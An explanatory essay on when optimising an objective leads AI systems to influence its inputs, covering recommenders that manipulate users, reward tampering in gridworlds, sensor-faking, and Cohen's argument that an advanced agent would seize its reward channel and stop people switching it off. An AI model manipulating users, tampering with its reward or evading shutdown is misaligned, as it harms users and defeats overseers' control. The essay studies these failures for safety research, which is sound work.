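# When Does Optimising an Outcome Also Optimise the Variables That Feed It?

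## What an input is, and what it means for optimisation to reach it

Developers build a machine-learning system around a score, and training improves that score. The score depends on things outside the system, such as what people click, how they rate an answer, or what a sensor reads. Researchers disagree about when training for a better score also trains the system to influence those things.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the simple example of a recommender, a program that chooses which posts or articles to show each user. Its owners judge it by how accurately it predicts what people will click. Accuracy can rise because the predictions get better or because the users become easier to predict.

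A recommender's accuracy can depend heavily on its users. Suppose half of them follow one football club and click on little else, so the recommender predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. The other half have more varied tastes, and it predicts their clicks correctly 60% of the time, which makes overall accuracy 75%. Months of work on the model might raise accuracy for the second group to 70% and overall accuracy to 80%. If the second group got bored and left, overall accuracy would rise to 90% with no improvement to the model.

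A news outlet that runs inflammatory stories may change its audience by attracting people with extreme views and putting off moderates. Users can also become more predictable without anyone leaving. Exposure to a fake story makes people rate it as more accurate later, and presumably makes them keener on stories like it. When a system's own behaviour changes its data in either of these ways, Krueger and colleagues call the result auto-induced distributional shift.

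In this example prediction accuracy is the objective, meaning the quantity that developers train or design a system to raise or lower. An input is any variable whose value goes into the calculation of the objective. (Machine-learning papers more often use "input" for whatever a model reads before it answers, and one variable can be an input in both senses.) Accuracy compares a prediction with a click, so both are inputs. The users' tastes and the mix of people on the service are indirect inputs, because they affect the clicks. The intended route is how the designers meant the objective to be improved, which here is by predicting better. The policy is the finished system's rule for choosing what to do, such as "show this reader the match report", and the training algorithm is the procedure that shaped the rule. A policy can have effects on users that the training algorithm could not detect.

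### Which inputs the argument is about

A score changes only when something it depends on changes, so every objective improves through some input. This is usually acceptable. For example, Krueger and colleagues mention an algorithm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and avoid the crash. The system has then made its own prediction false and changed its own data, which is what its designers wanted.

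The argument concerns inputs that designers meant to leave alone, and the standard example is a user's political opinions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes designers who want a recommender to get clicks by matching posts to each user's interests, not by showing the user polarising material until the clicks become more predictable. Including the opinions in the objective would not help much, because someone would then have to specify which opinions people ought to hold. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a variable "delicate" when it is both hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

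An input can also be something that designers meant only as a measurement. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) discusses a program that recommends a calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The program cannot observe physical activity directly, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. As long as the objective is fitness, a more accurate step count helps the program, but a higher one has no value in itself. If the developers have no good way to measure fitness and score the program on steps instead, the step count becomes an input to the objective, and strapping the tracker to a dog would raise the score.

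A social media platform that ranks by engagement, such as clicks, is in much the same position as the developers who score steps. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 US users of X. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values that users state.

### Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and planning

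In supervised learning, developers start with examples labelled with the right answers. For the recommender, these might be a million records of a user, an article and whether the user clicked. A neural network, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, produces a prediction for each record. A loss function measures how wrong the prediction was, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The standard theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the network's predictions don't affect the examples it is trained on later. That assumption is safe when training on an archive of last year's clicks, and the network can then lower its loss only by predicting better. It fails in online learning, when a deployed system keeps learning from people who have already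 seen its output. Krueger and colleagues point out that, in practice, a system can often still gain from a shift in the data.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards rather than from labelled correct answers. It takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions more likely when more reward follows them. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of a sum over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the learner myopic. With γ near 1, later rewards can outweigh an immediate loss. For example, showing an article that loses a tenth of a click today but adds a twentieth of a click on each of the next ten visits gives a higher total.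 This kind of training is meant to make the system change the world, so a shift in the data that the system itself causes is normally welcome. Recommenders were traditionally myopic, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) already described optimising long-term engagement, typically by reinforcement learning, as a growing trend.

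Either kind of training usually produces a network, which need not work like a planner. A planner uses a model of how the world responds to actions to predict how each candidate action would affect the objective, then takes the best one, much as a chess program chooses moves. If the model includes the fact that polarising posts make clicks more predictable, a thorough enough search will find that option even if no system has ever tried it. A plain network computes an output from a user's profile without such a search, and the output reflects whatever behaviour past updates strengthened. It can develop a manipulative habit only if manipulative behaviour, or behaviour that generalises to it, occurs during training and the training algorithm credits that behaviour with the gain that followed.

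The line between planning and training is not sharp, since some systems combine a network with a search, and a network may learn to do something like planning internally. The distinction still matters for reading the theoretical literature. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines incentives in terms of optimal policies, those with the highest expected value of the objective. A perfect planner would pick such a policy, but training may not find one.

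### Present, revealed and pursued

To describe that gap, Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for some behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the objective. This depends on the objective and the world, not on whether any learner could act on the incentive. In the football example, the incentive to drive people away is present because the two groups differ in predictability. If the recommender had guessed right 75% of the time for both, it would gain nothing from people leaving.

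An incentive can exist without optimisation acting on it. Developers judge a supervised model on a test set, a batch of examples they keep out of training. A model fitted to the quirks of those examples would score higher, so there is an incentive to fit them. But no training update uses the test set, and Krueger and colleagues observe that withholding it effectively hides the incentive.

An incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour, at better than chance rates, given enough capacity and training. A myopic recommender may never learn that its choices affect who comes back next month. If the training procedure uses a longer time horizon, the same incentive can be revealed. The recommender may still not pursue it, because working out which recommendations will make the wanderers leave may be too hard to learn, or because another method, such as narrowing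 the tastes of those who stay, may raise accuracy more.

It is *pursued* when the learner performs the behaviour. For example, a recommender might keep its accuracy up by showing the wanderers things they dislike, so that they leave and the more predictable audience remains. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, user interests drifted faster after the researchers added an outer layer of selection to the training but left the performance measure unchanged.

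The middle category makes it hard to draw conclusions from good behaviour. A system may leave its users alone because its training hides the incentive, or because it is too small, or has trained too briefly, to find the opportunity. The two cases look the same from outside, but a bigger model and a longer training run would end the good behaviour only in the second. Krueger and colleagues concede that it is generally hard to tell by experiment which incentives a learner's training has revealed.

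### Inputs that move although nothing favoured moving them

The definition of "pursued" covers what a system does but not why, so it allows a fourth case, in which the input moves for reasons unrelated to the objective. Farquhar and colleagues reused the simulated recommender from the earlier paper, and one of the policies they ran chose articles completely at random. That policy learned nothing, but user preferences still drifted because the simulation makes people more interested in whatever they see.

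Random choice is an extreme case, and the more realistic one is harder to spot. An accurate recommender keeps showing football to a football fan because the fan clicks on it. In the same simulation, preferences drift faster when a user keeps seeing the same topic, so better prediction speeds up the drift even if training gives no credit for the drift. Optimisation pressure is the tendency of a planning, training or selection process to favour behaviour that improves the objective. It *reaches* an input when the process favours a behaviour because of what the behaviour does to that input. Here the pressure reaches the predictions but not the fan's tastes, which narrow as a by-product.

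Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define precisely what *because* means here. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates a test that goes back to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Under this test, an effect on the input was part of the agent's reason for choosing a policy if some alternative policy would serve the agent at least as well once that effect was guaranteed whatever the agent did. Suppose a recommender bores the wanderers into leaving. If they were certain to leave anyway, it could drop the boring articles and lose nothing, so their leaving was part of the reason for showing those articles. For the accurate recommender, football would still be the best thing to show even if the fan's tastes were going to narrow regardless, so the narrowing was not part of the reason for showing it. For a network with no plans of its own, the same test can be applied to the training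 process, by asking whether training would still have favoured the behaviour if the effect were already fixed.

Everitt and colleagues give a more everyday example about fitness. Exercise produces dirty gym clothes, but dirtying the clothes in some other way makes nobody fitter, so a system that optimises fitness gains nothing by controlling how dirty the clothes are.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, deliberately counting side effects as incentives for influence. It gives the example of an objective that rewards a policy only for being random. Optimisation then selects a maximally random policy without regard to people, but the random behaviour might still change their preferences in ways that would not otherwise have happened. The paper counts this as an incentive for influence, while the narrower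 usage counts it as a side effect. The broader definition is reasonable because engineers who remove incentives tend to assume that any remaining influence is harmless, and the example shows that this can be false.

The distinction is probably no comfort to a person whose opinions have shifted, but it matters to someone trying to stop the shift, because removing an incentive won't prevent a shift that is a by-product. Krueger and colleagues point out in a footnote that a system without an incentive to change people's preferences differs from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, since people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

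Evidence from real platforms mostly shows that inputs change, but not why. In a field experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US participants to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction, while the opposite switch had no comparable effect. This is strong evidence that a ranking system can change what its users think. But the experiment compared two feeds, not two ways of training one, so it doesn't show whether training favoured the political shift or only the engagement that came with it.

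The people who write the posts respond too. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that they learn from engagement ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of material for everyone. The stock of posts would then be another input that changes, and the argument doesn't depend on anyone having trained the ranking system to change it.

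Researchers give three main answers to when optimisation reaches an input that the designers meant to leave alone. The first is that this follows from pursuing any outcome, because a system that is good enough at raising a score will use any input it can move to raise it. The second is that it happens only when the objective was badly specified, because a score that captured what the designers meant would give no credit for it. The third is that the details of the training method, rather than the objective, determine which of the available routes to a better score a system learns to take.

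## The view that pursuing an outcome means pursuing its inputs

The argument for the first answer is that an agent that does whatever raises its objective most will change an input whenever changing it would raise the objective most. This requires no malice, malfunction or special interest in the input. A chess program gives up a pawn because that leads to a win, and a recommender might stir up its readers because that leads to clicks. Both are instrumental goals, meaning things worth bringing about because they raise the objective.

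Stated this way, the argument is almost a tautology, and few critics dispute its logic. They dispute whether real systems meet its four conditions, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

The agent has to be able to affect the input, which a model that only predicts last year's clicks cannot do.

The agent also has to know or learn about the effect. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance or harder goals require a more accurate model. This result makes it harder to argue that a capable, general agent would miss an opportunity to influence its score. It is less relevant to narrow systems, because an agent that has only dealt with chess positions needs a good model of chess but not of the computer that records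 who won.

Optimising an outcome leads a system to change an input only if that change improves the outcome more than the alternatives do. In the football example, driving away the users with varied tastes raises accuracy. But with 1,000 users and one prediction for each, it also cuts the number of correct predictions from 750 to 450. A recommender scored on the number of correct predictions would therefore do worse by driving people away, although it has the same power over its users as one scored on accuracy.

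Finally, the agent has to maximise the objective. A planner that searches every option does so by construction, but critics reply that trained networks do not maximise the score used to train them. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, defend the study of incentives as a guide to behaviour "in the limit of increasing capability". They accept that a real system's behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, data and even the random seed.

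### Drawing the argument as a graph

Researchers can check part of the argument with a causal influence diagram, which is a graph of what can affect what. In the version Everitt and Hutter use, squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for other variables, and diamonds for the quantities the agent maximises. An arrow into a circle or diamond stands for a causal effect, and an arrow into a square stands for information the agent has when it decides.

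For the recommender, the square is the choice of posts and the diamond is clicks. One arrow runs from posts to clicks, because people click on posts that interest them. Another runs from posts to the user's later opinions, and a third from those opinions to clicks, so there is a directed path from the decision to the objective (posts → later opinions → clicks). The user's original opinions are a separate circle. They also affect clicks, and the recommender would gain if it could set them, but no arrow runs to them from posts, because the user held them before the recommender chose anything.

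In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about what they call an instrumental control incentive. Take an optimal policy and pick a variable X. Now imagine that X had the value that some other decision d would have given it, while the policy's actual decision kept all its other effects. The agent has an incentive to control X if this swap changes the expected objective under every optimal policy:

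E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the objective, E is its expected value given what the agent has observed, and X_d is the value X would have under decision d.

For example, the optimal policy might show a polarising post that the user clicks with probability 0.4. If the user saw the same post but held the calmer opinions that a neutral post would have left, the probability of a click might fall to 0.3. The two sides of the formula would then differ, and part of the policy's success would come from its effect on the user's opinions.

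The theorem applies to diagrams with a single decision. Such a diagram allows an incentive to control X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the objective. The "only if" direction is easy to prove. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the objective. Replacing X with X_d then makes no difference to U, whatever numbers go with the arrows, so controlling X cannot be an instrumental goal.

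The other half shows only that a path makes an incentive possible. Given a path, Everitt and colleagues show how to choose numbers for which the incentive exists, but the real system may have different numbers. For example, agitated users might click more on politics and less on everything else, so that the two effects cancel. The path would still be there, but the recommender would gain nothing from agitating anyone. Everitt and Hutter give another exception, in which the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every situation, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. They therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward.

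The method also cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and whoever draws the diagram has to know the causal relationships already. A developer who forgets an arrow could wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

Some paths are harmless because they run through the agent's own later decisions. A robot that wipes its dirty camera lens sees better, acts better and earns more reward. Everitt and Hutter call this an incentive for better information and do not count it as tampering. They worry about paths that reach the reward without passing through the agent's later decisions. The robot would use such a path if it taped a picture over the lens and the program that computes the reward wrongly classified the picture as a finished job.

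A diagram does not show that the agent knows about a path or that it maximises anything. Everitt and Hutter usually use one diagram to represent both the world and the agent's beliefs about it, because a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn most of what is relevant. The theorem assumes maximisation.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the argument with a small grid modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, where an agent pushes objects from tile to tile. The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. The designers want the diamond in a goal area and the rocks kept out of it, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

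The reward that the agent actually receives depends on two settings, which are themselves part of the grid:

observed reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1. The settings start the wrong way round, so rocks earn +1 and the diamond earns −1. If the agent visits the tile where the user stands, the user corrects both settings. If the agent steps on a tile that holds a setting, that setting flips. The designers intend the agent to visit the user and keep off the setting tiles, but the agent can do otherwise.

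The formula gives these rewards for three plans, assuming that the goal area has room for every object:

| What the agent does | Diamond setting | Rock setting | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the user and delivers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, flips the diamond setting and delivers everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

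A standard agent, one that maximises observed reward by any available means, ends up with both settings at +1 and collects everything. It earns three times as much as an agent that does the job properly. But by the designers' measure, it does worse than an agent that never moves, which would score 0.

The result depends on how long the agent has. Suppose the honest plan takes 10 steps to set up and the tampering plan takes 25 (invented timings), and that we count rewards only after setup. In a 30-step episode, the honest plan earns 20 × 1 = 20 and the tampering plan earns 5 × 3 = 15, so a maximiser choosing between them would pick the honest one. In a 100-step episode, the totals are 90 and 225, so it would pick tampering, even though its powers and knowledge are the same.

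In the causal influence diagram for this grid, one path runs from the agent's action to the reward through the position of the objects, and another runs through the settings. A maximiser chooses between them only by the size of the reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that an ordinary formal description of the environment is not enough to identify tampering. The description must also specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which ways of changing it the designers accept.

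The table describes an ideal planner, but a learning agent can find the same kind of strategy. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent in an earlier version of the grid, where the agent changes the reward by pushing words around. The agent quickly learned that tampering increased its reward. It collected more reward than an agent with a redesigned objective but was much worse at collecting diamonds. This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can lead an agent to tamper with an input when the opportunity is nearby, but weaker evidence about large environments, where an agent might never find the opportunity.

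### Fooling the reward function

In that grid the agent changes the rule that turns rocks and diamonds into reward. An agent can also leave the rule alone and feed it false information, which is reward-input tampering. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so the car stops driving.

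They also describe a version of the grid for this case. The agent can observe only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The fakes stay there as the agent walks around, but a fifth would clear them all. The grid has one real diamond, so without fakes the agent earns at most 1 per step. The plan with the highest reward is to collect four fakes and then go to the goal area, which would earn 4 per step if the goal area filled the view.

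This kind of tampering is hard to define. An agent also changes what the reward function receives when it turns its head, which nobody minds, and a camera with a photograph in front of it is still working normally. Everitt and Hutter therefore define tampering by the link between the observation and the facts that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. The agent tampers when it pushes that link outside the range the designers intended.

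They trace the problem to the "delusion box" of Ring and Orseau (2011). In the extreme case, a highly capable AI builds a box around itself and its reward function and controls everything that enters. It can then show itself a perfect world, whatever is happening outside.

If an agent inside such a box relies on the same observations as its reward function, faking them deprives it of some accurate information, which it may need to keep the rewards coming. Everitt and Hutter credit Ring and Orseau with this point as well. An agent with separate sensors avoids this problem, because it can fake the reward function's observations while keeping its own accurate. Separate sensors therefore strengthen the incentive to tamper, even though they might look like a sensible precaution.

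### When the measure itself is perfect

The designers in these examples could hope to fix the problem with a better measure. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent may interfere with its reward even when the measure has no faults.

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the camera's image as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience what produces reward. Reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number that reaches the camera. Both hypotheses fit the agent's experience so far,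 because the two numbers have always matched.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by putting a piece of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box. No experiment could refute the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera sees in the same way, because every reward the agent receives has come through the camera. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees.

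If the agent edited the number and then stopped, people would notice and switch it off, and it would lose all later rewards. It does better if it also prevents anyone from interfering. Some risk to the camera always remains, for example from asteroids or meddling humans, and more energy can always reduce that risk a little. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would end up competing with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and would lose.

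The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restates in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Cohen also describes agents for which some of these assumptions would fail, both in that essay and in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

| Assumption | An agent for which it would fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from | A narrow system that performs well without asking what earns reward |
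| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out | A deliberately pessimistic agent that judges every plan by the worst plausible outcome |
| 3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis (the box) over the other one (the camera) | A chess program that has only ever dealt with chess |
| 4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little | An agent that counts only the next few rewards |
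| 5. If no theoretical argument rules a feat out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task ends |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win | An agent no better than people at gaining control of resources |

The first four are enough to conclude that the agent would run the experiment with the paper. The argument then uses the last two to conclude that this would lead to a catastrophe. Someone could therefore reject Cohen's forecast about human survival and still accept that the agent would try to control the camera.

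The best-known objection to the first assumption is that training uses reward to select a policy, but the resulting policy need not try to get reward, even if it fully understands where reward comes from. The interviewer on Hear This Idea raised this objection with Cohen, citing Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target".

Cohen replies with an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds finding out what raises the score and the rest doing it. Cohen concludes that an agent that can do this is deliberately optimising its score, however its motives are described. The reply is convincing about such games, because a system that ignored the score would fail at them. But a person can study the score closely to learn how a game works and still see no point in hacking the scoreboard. The example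 shows that a capable agent needs to treat the score as evidence of what to do, but it doesn't quite show that the agent would keep pursuing the score after learning how to fake it.

This disagreement is partly about words. The critics would say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning and has a huge bias against any other hypothesis. In Cohen's terms, the critics are denying the third assumption, and the useful question is how strong such a bias is likely to be in a given system.

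Cohen thinks simplicity is a strong enough reason for a chess agent to favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, which is much simpler than one about a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. The advantage shrinks when an agent works in the real world, because it then needs to know about computers and cameras anyway. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, under which reward equals the number the camera records except when someone signals that it doesn't count. But enough complications of this kind might make the camera hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like people to investigate that.

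Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose, as a rough example, that the agent has been getting a reward of 0.5 per step, and full control of the camera would give it 1. It thinks the camera hypothesis has a 1% chance of being right, and it would have to give up one step's reward to test it. Ignoring the effort of taking control, the test offers an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for each later step, so it is worthwhile only if more than 100 steps remain. An agent that counts only the next five rewards would not run the test, while one that plans over a million steps would test even a very unlikely hypothesis. Cohen mentions in the interview that a short time limit has its own weakness, because an agent that is meant to maximise reward until a timer runs out could also gain by breaking the timer.

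By Cohen's estimates in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, assumptions 2, 3 and 4 are the most likely to fail. The estimates are for very advanced agents whose developers make no special effort to avoid the problem. Cohen gives a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of these agents, a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35%, and a 30% chance that assumption 4 fails for at least 30%. Cohen deliberately made all the estimates optimistic, so they are upper limits on the hope that these assumptions fail, not best guesses. They are also one person's judgement and are not based on experiments.

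If the assumptions hold, better measurement does not solve the problem. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that "specification gaming" is an unfortunate term because it suggests designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward correctly. The magic box's number is correct by definition, but the agent still goes wrong because the number must reach it through some physical channel, and the agent can gain by controlling that channel.

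### Variables that the objective leaves out

People often confuse this argument with a claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

The simplest case is a fixed budget. Suppose a system has 10 units of money to divide between speed, x, and safety, y, and its objective is x alone. The best choice is x = 10 and y = 0. Safety falls to its lowest possible value, even though it doesn't appear in the objective, because spending anything on safety would leave less for speed.

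In a causal influence diagram, the decision would have arrows to both speed and safety, but only speed would have an arrow to the objective. No path from the decision to the objective runs through safety, so the system has no instrumental goal to reduce it. The system would still put everything into speed if safety were guaranteed to stay at zero whatever it did, so the loss of safety is a predictable side effect.

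The two kinds of problem also need different remedies. In the budget example, developers can improve matters by adding safety to the objective with a suitable weight. In the cases of the camera reading and the user's opinions, the variable already affects the objective, which is why the agent gains by changing it.

Some of the confusion probably arises because Russell has made both claims. Everitt and colleagues cite his separate hypothesis that an advanced system would try to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward, and classify this as an instrumental control incentive. The two effects can also occur together, as they do in Cohen's story. The agent controls the camera because the camera determines its reward. People lose the energy they need to grow food because that energy is useful for guarding the camera and the agent's reward does not depend on whether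 they eat.

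## The view that influence on inputs shows a badly specified objective

People who hold this view can accept that a capable system will use whatever inputs it can influence, but they blame those who wrote the objective. If a recommender stirs up its readers to get clicks, clicks were a poor proxy for what the company wanted. They think developers should treat the influence as a symptom of a badly specified objective.

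Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) state this view in *Specification gaming*. In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing a block is difficult, so the arm flipped the red block over, which left the bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm", since the algorithm had done its job of finding a way to get reward.

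The arm did not alter anything that computed its reward, but the same diagnosis can cover systems that do. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent's actions in the real world can affect the task specification, because the reward function is stored on a computer and preferences are in people's heads. Designers commonly assume that this cannot happen. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy its users, which could earn a high reward either by giving useful directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

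Applied to inputs, the argument goes like this:

1. The designers wanted a better outcome by a particular route, such as higher accuracy through better predictions.
2. The objective measures only the outcome, so it gives equal credit for equal improvements by any route.
3. The system improves the outcome by changing an input that the designers meant to leave alone, and training or planning favoured this because of the credit.
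4. An objective that expressed everything the designers meant would have given no credit for that change, so the written objective left something out.

The clause about credit is needed because an input can also drift as a by-product, which is no evidence about the objective either way.

Krueger and colleagues say the recommender's designers "only told it about the ends", so the learner had no way of knowing that some means counted as cheating. They call this a specification problem, a term they take from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a set of small test worlds for reinforcement learning. Each world has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers want. A specification problem is one where this score differs from the agent's reward.

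A short calculation shows how one score can credit two routes. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, splits the error of a newly deployed model into two parts:

error after deployment = error on current users + (error on the users it ends up with − error on current users)

The survey calls it *learning* when a model lowers the first part and *steering* when it lowers the part in brackets. In the football example, months of work produced a model that was wrong about 20% of the current users' clicks. Nobody left, so its error after deployment is 20 + 0 = 20%. A model that bores the wanderers into leaving is wrong 25% of the time on the current users but only 10% on those who stay, so its error is 25 + (10 − 25) = 10%. The steering model gets the better score because the designers wanted to lower the first part but scored the models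 on the sum.

### What a reward function takes for granted

A reward function usually matches what its designers want only while certain conditions hold. Everitt and Hutter call these the intended-RF (reward function) conditions. Typical conditions are that the agent does not change the source code of the reward program or interfere with the feedback that trains it. The users may never have stated these conditions. Under their definition, an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of the conditions fail.

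In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and stays off the tiles that hold the settings. If an agent steps once on each of those tiles, the diamond setting flips from −1 to +1 and the rock setting from +1 to −1, which is the correction the user would have made. The agent then earns reward for the right things, but it has still tampered, because it changed the settings in a way the conditions rule out.

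This is why nobody can identify tampering from the mathematics alone. A formal list of the grid's states, actions and rewards would include two ways of reaching the same pair of settings, but it wouldn't mark one as a correction and the other as interference. Everitt and Hutter have to add the intended reward function to the model, and a list of the situations and actions that satisfy the conditions. Both additions describe what the designers had in mind, which nobody could discover by studying the grid.

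The essay *Defining AI wireheading* finds that wireheading, in which a system takes over the measure of its own success, depends on intent in the same way. Its example is a weather-controlling AI rewarded for raising air pressure. Setting every barometer in the world to a high reading is clearly wireheading, and so is building a small dome around each barometer and pumping in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be terrible, but it would raise the actual pressure, so the essay classes it as a different failure. The domes could also grow until they merged into one around the planet, and no particular size marks the point where wireheading stops. If the designers had only wanted high readings, setting the barometers would be a correct solution.

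The diagnosis is not arbitrary, because the designers of the grid wanted diamonds and an agent that delivers rocks has failed them. But the argument is only as firm as the facts about what someone intended, and those facts may be unsettled when the input is a person's preferences, since preferences change.

### Influence that the designers want

A collision warning that makes drivers brake influences its own inputs, but that does not make it defective. Krueger and colleagues distinguish it from the news recommender by asking whether the influence serves the system's goal. The warning is meant to reduce collisions, and making drivers brake does that. The recommender is meant to predict its existing readers better, so making readers leave does not serve its goal.

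*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) compares two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, so that staff can give them extra care. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would have returned without extra care, and the care cuts this to 30. The share of correct flags falls from 60% to 30% because the model was useful. The other kind predicts death. Doctors who see a high predicted risk may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

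An accuracy score would therefore favour the harmful influence and penalise the wanted one. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes the general tension between forecasting people's outcomes and improving them, since a successful intervention makes the original forecast look wrong. *Performative Prediction* discusses an early-warning system for school dropouts in Wisconsin. If the warnings worked, fewer of the predicted dropouts would drop out, and the predictions would look wrong too.

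These cases refute the claim that influence is always a fault, but not the four-step argument, which concerns only inputs that designers meant to leave alone. They slightly support that argument by showing that accuracy is a bad objective for a warning system, whether or not the system influences anyone improperly.

The drawback is that an observer who sees only the influence cannot tell whether the objective was at fault. Designers may also disagree about what they want. Fybish and Susnjak report that Khosrowi distinguishes an "appraisal" view, which treats a prediction's influence as potentially good, from a "mitigation" view, on which modellers should predict people's responses and counteract them. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because appraisal may let values shape a model until it loses credibility, and mitigation may discard real benefits.

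### Whether to blame the objective or the algorithm

A harder objection starts from the finding that a recommender can begin to exploit its users after a change in the learning algorithm, even when the performance measure stays the same. If the objective was the same before and after, it can hardly be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues conclude that performance metrics are "incomplete specifications", because they specify the ends while the choice of learning algorithm helps to specify the means.

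A passenger who asks a taxi driver to get to the airport as fast as possible relies on the driver to stay off the pavement without being told, and most drivers do. Similarly, an algorithm that gives no credit for long-term effects on users can make up for an objective that fails to exclude those effects.

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards. But they treat algorithm design separately, as a field that aims for high reward and in which gaming the specification is a sign of success. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* took this to mean that people who design algorithms had nothing to contribute to building aligned agents, and asked whether they intended this. Krakovna and colleagues do suggest some possible role for algorithm design, since they ask whether agents could correct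 a designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them.

Defenders of the flaw argument can reply that the algorithm is part of the specification. This works, but it changes their claim. The original claim, that the objective was wrong, seems false of the magic box from the previous section, whose number is correct by definition and whose agent still has reason to control the camera. The new claim is that something in the design did not match what the designers meant, which is true of nearly all unwanted behaviour and gives a developer little idea what to change.

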